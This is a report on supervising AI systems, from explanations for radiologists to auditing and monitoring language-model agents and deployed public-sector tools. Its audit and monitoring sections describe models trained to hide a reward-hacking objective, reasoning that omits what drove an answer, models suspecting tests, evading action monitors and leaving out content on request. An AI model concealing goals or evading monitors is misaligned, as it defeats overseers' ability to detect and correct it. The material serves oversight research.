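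The simplest way to adapt explanations is to let supervisors open further detail when they want it, because the software doesn't have to guess who is an expert. But supervisors open the detail when something looks wrong, so they have no reason to open it when the tool misses a bleed. *Adjust for Trust* proposes adapting to a person's current trust, but low trust in an answer may be justified.

### A rule for the amount of detail

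A deployer can keep adding detail until the harm avoided by the next piece equals the cost of reading it. In the terms of the harm formula, the next piece is worth adding if

qMΔd − (1 − q)KΔf > wt

where t is the additional reading time per case and w is the cost of a unit of the supervisor's time. As before, q is the AI's error rate, M and K are the harms of a missed error and a false override, and Δd and Δf are the changes in the catch rate and the false override rate.

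In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The deployer can show the supervisor only the verdict, add a short reason the supervisor can check, or add a full account of how the system reached the verdict. For now, the example leaves out cases where the supervisor overrides a correct verdict.

| | Verdict only | Short checkable reason | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per case | – | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
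| Novice's catch rate | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Expert's catch rate | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Errors caught by a novice | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Errors caught by an expert | 250 | 275 | 350 |

The novice does best with the short reason. Reading it for the 10,000 cases takes about 28 hours and helps the novice catch 100 more errors, or one for every 17 minutes of reading. The full account would take another 139 hours to read, and the novice would catch 50 fewer errors than with the short reason.

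With the short reason, the expert catches only 25 more errors than with the verdict alone, and spends about 1.1 extra hours for each one. The full account takes another 50 seconds per case, or about 139 hours in all, and helps the expert catch another 75 errors. It is worth using if catching an error is worth more than about 1.9 hours of the expert's work. If catching an error is worth less than 1.1 hours, the expert should see only the verdict.

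The expert may therefore need either more or less explanation than the novice, depending on how much time a missed error wastes and how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases instead of 5%, with the same catch rates, the full account would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than about 9.3 hours.

False overrides could reverse these results. As in the earlier example, if a false override were as harmful as a missed error, a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the false override rate would cancel 75 additional catches. A deployer therefore has to measure both the catch rate and the false override rate before it can apply the rule.

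A deployer following the rule can also stop too early. Suppose the short reason raised the expert's catch rate by only one point, to 51%. Each additional error caught would then take 5.6 hours, and a deployer that loses two hours per missed error would reject the short reason and stop there. But going straight from the verdict to the full account would still catch 100 more errors at about 1.7 hours each. When understanding comes only after a certain amount of detail, the deployer has to compare all the levels with one another.

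Experts may spend less time per error caught if they open the full account only when a case looks doubtful. In another invented example, if the expert opened it in only 2,000 cases, and these contained 50 of the 75 additional errors, each catch would take 33 minutes instead of 1.9 hours. The expert would miss the other 25 errors because nothing about them looked doubtful.

Experts catch more errors with the full account, but they also take more care over the case. They might also catch more errors if they spent the same 50 seconds looking at the case again. To measure what the explanation itself contributes, a deployer has to give a comparison group the additional time without the account.

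### Three kinds of deployer

The experiments compared individuals, not organisations, so applying their results to deployers is an inference. The table below shows what three kinds of deployer would need.

| | Engineers and domain experts | Domain experts only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | Access for testing, details of the inputs and training data | Error rates by type of case, known weaknesses in the language of the field | An outside evaluation on similar cases, a plain list of uses to avoid |
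| In daily review | Short reasons for supervisors, full accounts on demand, logs for engineers | Short reasons, with full accounts where errors are costly | Outputs that anyone can check, and a specialist for the rest |
| After an incident | Everything needed to reproduce the fault | The developer's diagnosis, and a way to find similar past cases | An outside investigator, and the ability to stop using the system |

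A hospital group with its own engineers can use the most detail, but mostly outside daily review. In an invented example, the engineers spend 100 hours studying a full technical account of the system and find a fault whose repair lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%. If the experts reviewing the cases catch 55% of errors, the repair prevents 45 missed errors in 10,000 cases, which is 2.2 hours of engineers' time for each one. Over 50,000 cases, the time falls to 27 minutes each, because the engineers study the account only once. The radiologists should not receive the same document, since specialists often reject technical explanations.

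A hospital with radiologists but no engineers needs the tool's weaknesses described in terms a radiologist can act on, such as "often misses bleeds after surgery". Before using the tool, the radiologists should also see a general account of what it relies on. The experiments on delegation support providing this account, although they involved apartments and loans. After an incident, the radiologists can recheck the patients but probably can't find the cause in the software, so the hospital should secure the developer's help in the purchase contract. Simkute also recommends continuing contact between specialists and developers.

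A deployer with neither kind of expertise should choose tasks in which its staff can verify the answer. For example, an office worker can check an invoice total extracted by an AI against the invoice itself, and the only explanation needed is a box around the right figure on the page. The maze experiments support short, checkable explanations for lay people, and the lending research supports adding some knowledge of the field. The advice on what each deployer needs after an incident is all inference, because none of these studies followed an organisation through one.

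More detail cannot replace expertise when readers lack the knowledge to interpret it, or could not find the right answer even after rejecting the wrong one. The clinicians who saw a biased model's heatmaps gained little from them, even though the heatmaps highlighted bone, which was a clue to the bias. High school graduates who read an AI's full reasoning on very hard exam problems still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. A clinic with nobody who can read a head scan has the same problem, however good the tool's explanations are, and should pay a radiologist to read the scans.

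## Audits and monitoring of language models and agents

A radiologist who checks a bleed detector's output compares one answer with one scan. A language model may write a forty-page report or change thousands of lines of code, and the mistake could be anywhere in it. Agents are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they are even harder to supervise. An agent might delete a file at step 40 because it misread an email at step 12, and a person who sees only the finished work is too late to prevent the deletion.

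Specialists and other AI systems therefore do much of the supervision. Auditors examine a model for hidden faults, usually before its release, and monitors check what it does in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Monitors have to detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

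The explanation in these cases is usually the model's visible reasoning, a critique written by an AI, or a reading of the model's internal activity. It still has to help the supervisor find more faults for the same effort, which is the fourth premise of the argument for explanation. This premise is easier to test when the supervisor is an AI, because researchers can repeat the same audit many times with and without the explanation.

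### Critiques

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiments on model-written critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out flaws in short summaries. Reviewers who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked without them. This comparison isolates the critiques' effect on the number of flaws found, but it doesn't count any correct passages that the critiques led reviewers to fault. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention.

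*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) looked at both missed bugs and false alarms. The researchers trained a model to criticise code and compared it with paid human reviewers, and with people who used the model's critiques to write their own. The model caught more bugs than the human reviewers but also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. So the AI found most of the bugs, and the people contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

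Critiques have an advantage over most explanations because they give reasons against an output, and a reader can often check those reasons. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, a programmer can run it on one. A critique that finds no faults is much less useful, because it doesn't let anyone verify that the program works.

The models in both experiments were far weaker than today's, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. A better critic model should find more faults, but it will usually be reviewing the output of a better model, whose remaining mistakes are harder to find.

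### The search for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up the most influential one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They aimed to build a model that secretly optimized for high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, which supposedly showed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes and also work out that it does so because it predicts that the reward model will score it highly.

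Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the numbers that define a model, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The three successful teams could search the data, retrain the model and study its internal activity, so their success does not show that studying internal activity was necessary. With only four teams, the result could also easily be chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time.

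Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the same target in 2026. They used an AI agent as the auditor and ran it repeatedly with different sets of tools. One tool was the method that translates a model's activations into English. Another was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features that a person or another model then has to interpret.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time when they had the translation tool, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. Since the target and the auditor stayed the same, this difference is good evidence that the translations helped.

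In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and translated the activations behind the answer. Some translations described the behaviour as exploiting known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test.

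Several details limit what an auditor of another model can expect:

- The translation tool began as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained traces of the planted documents. An auditor of a commercial model could start from a copy too, but only with the developer's cooperation.
- The result depended on which part of the network the tool read. Translations from a later layer named individual biases but never the reward model.
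- An AI graded the audit reports. The researchers had extended its instructions to give credit for evidence from the model's internal activity, because they thought the earlier grading undervalued it. This is reasonable, but it favours the translation tool.
- The target was always guilty. The test therefore measures something like a catch rate, and an auditor who accused every model of pleasing its reward model would have won each time.

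Even a 12% success rate may be useful if audits are cheap to repeat. If the runs were independent, 20 of them would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, compared with at most 46% at a 3% success rate. But about 18 of the 20 reports would still be wrong, and a real auditor has no answer key for identifying the correct ones.

#### More access can make an audit worse

Some agents could also search the target's training data. Those that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, did better than those that could search everything. Agents with access to everything mostly searched data from later stages, because they expected the problem to come from there. Agents with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The translation tool did not help these agents, and Fraser-Taliente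 and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction.

Additional information can never harm the ideal reasoner in Guo and colleagues' theorem, but these auditors had to choose where to look, so more material gave them more ways to waste effort. A deployer that asks a developer for complete documentation may have the same problem.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. In its tests, tools that produced good evidence in isolation often failed to improve an AI auditor's results. The auditor did best with tools that sent the target model many varied prompts, and these tools need no access to the model's internal activity. A supervisor can thus fail to use the right information even when an explanation contains it, as happened with the clinicians who saw a biased model's heatmaps.

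Simpler readings of internal activity may also help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron, a basic unit of the network, in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They report that this helps an auditor find behaviours that the retraining introduced. A deployer that downloads a modified version of an open model could make the same comparison if it has the original and someone with the technical expertise.

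### How far to trust a translation of internal activity

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how neural networks work to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models become more capable, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly.

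Translations of activations are particularly useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead to the training data and confirmed it by finding examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

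These translations usually get the general theme right even when the details are false. For example, a translation may name a king whom the text never mentions, although the text is about his dynasty. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations for several neighbouring words. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's motives are harder to check.

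Anthropic ran into this problem when it used translations to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, these signs appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned such a suspicion in its written reasoning. They appeared 26% of the time on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% of the time in ordinary conversations.

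Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected. When they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, signs of suspicion became less frequent or stayed the same. When they artificially strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, the signs became more frequent. These results support using the readings to compare tests, but they don't establish that the absolute figures are accurate. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail someone, the translations showed less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the researchers translated only fifty points in each very long answer.

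Translating every token would take a lot of computation because the tool writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each one it reads. If an agent produced 100,000 tokens in an afternoon and each translation took 300 (both figures are invented), the translations would total 30 million tokens, which a person or another model would then have to read.

### What visible reasoning reveals

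Visible reasoning takes almost no effort to obtain by comparison, because the model has already written it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, a model may write down a plan to cheat on a programming task and then produce code that looks ordinary.

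Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that led to its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A supervisor reading that reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument for an answer the model had taken from the hint.

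A monitor can still be useful without a perfect record of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from two less demanding properties, legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. The proposed test uses difficult problems that the model solves. A model can solve an easy problem without writing out the steps, so the reasoning it writes may not reflect how it reached the answer. On a hard problem, it may need the text as working memory, and a monitor can then read the steps.

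The usefulness of visible reasoning therefore depends on how much a model can do without it, which is increasing quickly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

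These tests do not show that the same holds outside mathematics. If it did, a monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could miss any decision that a skilled person could think through in half an hour, including most of the decisions an office agent makes in a day.

Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that saw only their actions.

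#### Why it is getting worse

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, traces these changes to the way developers build models. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some changes to a network's design increase this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its written reasoning, and so can training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

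This is awkward because every developer wants models that predict text better, but developers can avoid some other causes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, warns against rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks, since the reasoning may then reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding answers that please people may also indirectly make the reasoning more pleasing, because the same parts of the network often produce both the answers and the reasoning. The visible reasoning would then unintentionally drift towards explanations that are merely persuasive, like those in the earlier examples.

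According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This means the reasoning contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior", in the company's words as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

Reading a model's visible reasoning is still worthwhile for most overseers. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious steps, could prevent enough harm if visible reasoning became uninformative. If it can, the most important part of supervising agents will not require explanations.

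#### Measuring a monitor

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator for each so that an overseer can find the earliest one that has failed. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, since a weak monitor can still miss a mistake that the model's reasoning fully discloses.

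*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's first set of evaluations, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, so this score avoids the main weakness of counting only the bad cases flagged. But it gives both rates equal weight, however rare bad cases are.

In an invented example, an agent runs 10,000 tasks and 10 go wrong. One monitor flags 90% of the bad tasks and correctly passes 80% of the good ones. A second monitor flags 80% of the bad tasks and passes 90% of the good ones. Multiplying the two rates gives both monitors a score of 0.72, but the first catches 9 bad tasks and raises 1,998 false alarms, while the second catches 8 and raises 999. Whether one more catch is worth 999 more false alarms depends on what the agent could do and who has to review the alarms,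 so a bank would answer differently for an agent that handles payments than for one that handles meeting notes.

### When the supervisor is the user

Many agents have no specialist watching them. The person who gave the agent its task is also expected to supervise it, usually by approving its steps as it works.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent that operated websites containing dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices such as an unwanted subscription. In 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised the agent. But they focused on what the agent was doing and overlooked tricks elsewhere on the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and this guessing took attention away from the page. A short reason, such as "chose the cheapest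 ticket", might have left them more time to check the rest of the page, but the experiment did not test this.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervision of this kind wears down the people who do it. A user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's steps, checking its facts and foreseeing side effects. The requests for approval come so often that people begin to approve them without reading. Because the agent does the work, its users also get less practice and gradually lose the skills needed to judge it. Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, when she wrote that operators become less prepared for the rare case that needs a person as the system does more by itself.

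Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the training produces more of them, which encourages less scrutiny.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on automation research, studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, and programmers' accounts of their own boredom. They cite no experiment that measured how often the same supervisors caught agents' mistakes over months of oversight. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time per application when their AI was more accurate, which fits the argument, but a drop in effort during one experiment does not show that they lost skill.

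#### Whether more explanation would help

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs are part of the solution but not enough, for two reasons. First, an explanation depends on the reader's attention and judgement, which prolonged use of agents weakens, and it can also increase misplaced trust. Second, a better interface will not help a supervisor who has been approving requests for six hours or who never understood the task.

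Their first reason is strong against long explanations. An agent's reasoning, tool calls and plans already come faster than anyone can read them. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day, and each comes with an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read. That is about 67 minutes of reading. If fixed rules could settle 180 routine requests, the supervisor could give each of the other 20 more than three minutes for the same total care. (All these numbers are invented, and the gain disappears if the rules let the harmful requests through.)

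The argument is weaker against explanations that make checking quicker. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all its changes together, with old and new versions side by side. This resembles the drawn path in the maze experiments because a reader can see an unwanted deletion without following the agent's reasoning. They also suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, which software could do for many routine claims.

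Their other proposals concern the supervisor's working conditions. Deployers could rotate supervisors, enforce breaks, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding them for the number of approvals. Developers could require supervisors to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The evidence for this last idea is mixed, because the physicians in the heart-sound trial who had to judge first did no better than the others.

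The most useful proposal for a deployer may be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the supervisor catches. Neely suggested the same for staff who approve single outputs. Mitchell and colleagues would treat a missed error as a sign that the supervisor needs a break or retraining. A deployer could also show explanations with a random half of the planted errors and a random half of the correct work. After a few months, it would know how much the explanations changed the share of errors its staff caught and the share of correct work they wrongly overrode, and whether the effect faded as they got used to the agent.

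## What happens in deployed systems

Unlike hour-long experiments, studies of systems in use can show how people supervise a tool they have used for months, when other cases are waiting and a mistake could seriously harm a child or a patient. Deployers rarely introduce errors into real work on purpose, but a software fault at one deployer in Pennsylvania produced wrong outputs, and researchers later worked out how often the staff had gone along with them.

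Observing deployed systems has two serious weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigns explanations to staff, so a difference between two departments may come from their cases, training or managers. The right answer is also often unknown. If a radiologist dismisses a tool's warning and the patient never comes back, the hospital may never learn whether the warning was correct.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

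In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect are investigated. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, without giving reasons. If the predicted risk of the child having to leave home is high enough, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

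For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. The county discovered this only after the tool had gone into use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct scores for 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

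Screeners often made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, but about 30% of the others. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and for 15% of the others. A visit is closer to an independent check than the "correct" score, which is itself only a prediction.

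Screeners did less well when the program exaggerated the risk. They closed 43% of the cases that the program had labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases with that label. Some of those closures were probably sensible, because the score covers only part of what matters. For example, the county may have investigated the same family recently.

The screeners did all this without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to three things that probably helped. Screeners could open the county's records, which still held the correct information, and they had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to judge a family from the records alone. The study cannot separate the effects of these factors, and newer screeners who have always had a score may do worse.

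Alternatively, few screeners may have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A screener who reads the file and forms their own view will investigate more of the riskier families regardless of the score shown. The hotline would then be more an example of independent judgement, which Buijsman recommends, than of error detection.

If an explanation had listed the program's inputs, a screener might have seen a zero where the file showed several earlier reports. One such discovery could have led the county to fix the fault for every family. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that screeners might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

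### Radiologists and unexplained results

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, based on more than 500 hours of observation over ten months from January 2019. Each department had an AI tool that gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the tool's result, which usually differed from theirs.

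| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool showed | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age, such as 11 years 8 months |
| What radiologists could check it against | Many thin slices with adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Mammogram views, earlier images, health records | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight of these a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
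| What they did with the result | Often changed their judgement | Usually dismissed it | Rarely changed their judgement |

The lung and breast tools both marked spots on the image, but only the chest radiologists regularly used the marks. They zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it was part of a blood vessel, and compared it with older scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the report. The radiologists could make these checks because the scan allowed it and they were willing to spend extra time.

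The breast radiologists had plenty of evidence but hardly any time, and after years of seeing marks on harmless tissue, they had come to expect little from them. A written reason for each mark would have given them more to read. The hospital would probably have needed a tool with fewer false alarms, or a shorter worklist, to get them to look again.

The bone-age tool is the best candidate for an explanation. One radiologist asked whether they could find out which bones it had used, and said the radiologists might disagree with it if it relied on the wrist. The underlying algorithm could produce heatmaps showing this, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Heatmaps would not necessarily have improved diagnoses. In published tests, the tool's results matched radiologists' judgments of whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases, so a heatmap highlighting the wrist might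 have led the hospital's radiologists to reject correct results.

Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell which department made the best diagnoses, because the hospital seldom got full feedback on what happened to patients. The chest radiologists engaged with their tool more, but the study does not show whether they were right more often.

#### Years of warnings with heatmaps

A larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), has the same difficulty. It tracked 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. The scans were for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and showed the most important slice with a heatmap.

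Radiologists rejected 30% of these warnings in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. To take two hypothetical rates, if 10% of the warnings were false alarms, the decline could be entirely an improvement, but if 25% were, radiologists in the second year must have accepted more than half of the false alarms. Patient death rates were roughly the same before and after the tool arrived, which is reassuring but too crude a measure to settle the question.

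Second scans do not establish whether the radiologist or the tool was right either. Only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool did not detect, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

The hospital system's software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the tool's warnings, compared with 81% for both those who hardly ever did and those who did most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who hardly ever looked at the alerts bypassed the tool, while those who looked most often checked it closely. A hospital that tracked only the override rate could not distinguish these two groups.

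Every warning in this system came with a heatmap, so the study doesn't show what effect the heatmaps had. Even with these explanations and years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the warnings while others accepted nearly all of them.

### Three months of reading chat logs

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany. A chatbot helped the course's 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read at least five of its conversations a week and wrote comments on how it should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

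The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and discussed it less as the term went on. They complained most that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For the first two months the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. In week 9, the researchers used the comments to revise the chatbot's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

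At the same time, the tutors got a new interface. They liked being able to filter the conversations and share interesting ones with each other, and one said that sharing helped them understand the system better. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

The tutors also didn't know what counted as a mistake. Nobody had decided how much help the chatbot should give a student who was stuck, and tutors gave contradictory comments. An explanation of why the chatbot gave a particular hint would not have shown whether the hint gave away too much. The catch rate is meaningless until the teaching staff define what counts as an error.

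Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work but did not count the errors the tutors found. The study therefore can't show whether bored tutors missed more errors, which would be reasonable to test next.

### Two failures in public administration

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, using a risk-scoring system to help choose whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant had to review each flagged person by hand but got no information about why the score was high. The system also flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

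An accurate explanation that listed nationality among the reasons would have given the reviewer a chance to object, but it is unclear how many would have done so. Amnesty International says the system's design reinforced a belief within the institution that ethnicity and crime were linked. A reviewer who shared that belief might have found the explanation convincing.

Reviewers who saw one file at a time also could not easily notice the pattern. One rule selected people with high allowances and high risk scores for investigation. In 2018, the odds of being selected under this rule were about 3.5 times as high for people of foreign descent, according to figures published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Finding such a disparity requires comparing many cases, which is a job for systemic oversight. Explanations of single scores might have been most useful to the families,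 by giving them something specific to contest.

Poland's system for profiling the unemployed failed in a different way. From 2014, job centres used a computer-based interview and 24 pieces of data to place each person in one of three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. About 30% of people fell into the third category, and job centres had little to offer them. Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they overrode just under 1 in 100 results. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

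If the system put a hypothetical 10% of people in the wrong category, clerks could have corrected at most a tenth of these errors by overriding the result. But clerks may also have influenced results without overriding them, because they chose how to fit people's answers into fixed options, such as a list of 22 obstacles to finding work. AlgorithmWatch notes that decisions sometimes shifted to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

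Unemployed people could do little to correct errors themselves. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes rules that made it hard to change a person's category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal.

The score was based on 24 pieces of data, so the clerk's screen could easily have explained it by listing the points for each answer. This might have made an override easier to defend to a supervisor, since the clerk could have named the answer that led to the wrong category. But it would not have given the clerk time to read the list, and a clerk afraid of standing out would still have been safer agreeing with the computer. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case and still closed a third of them. The formal right to override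 seems to matter less than whether the organisation expects people to use it.

In Poland, an explanation was useful to people outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court for details of the system and then published the interview questions and scoring rules, which some people used to game the result. The national audit office concluded that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third category. After the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data in law, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

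### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Both countries' rules provided for a person to check the computer. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules can do harm. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that staff may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

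Green reviews research on how people use algorithms and concludes that they cannot reliably do what policies requiring human oversight expect of them. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and the ones that do discuss research usually mention that people rely on algorithms too much. Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes things worse, because it creates a false sense of security that lets a government adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject as inaccurate or unjust. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the clerk who approved the output when something goes wrong.

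Poland fits this argument well. The ministry could describe the profiling as advisory, although in many job centres the computer's result was effectively final. But the argument's second step depends on how often a promise of human review has led a government to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, which is hard to establish.

The best reply is that oversight fails for reasons a deployer can change. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shape how caseworkers supervise. For example, a clerk may approve everything because the queue is long, not because of an incurable bias. Allegheny County is the positive example. Its screeners had records, time and training, and they often acted against wrong scores. Ten of Green's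 41 documents concern either that county's tool or risk scores used in criminal courts.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes keeping human oversight but requiring deployers to assess continuously and rigorously whether it works, because oversight that nobody checks may even make things worse for the people affected.

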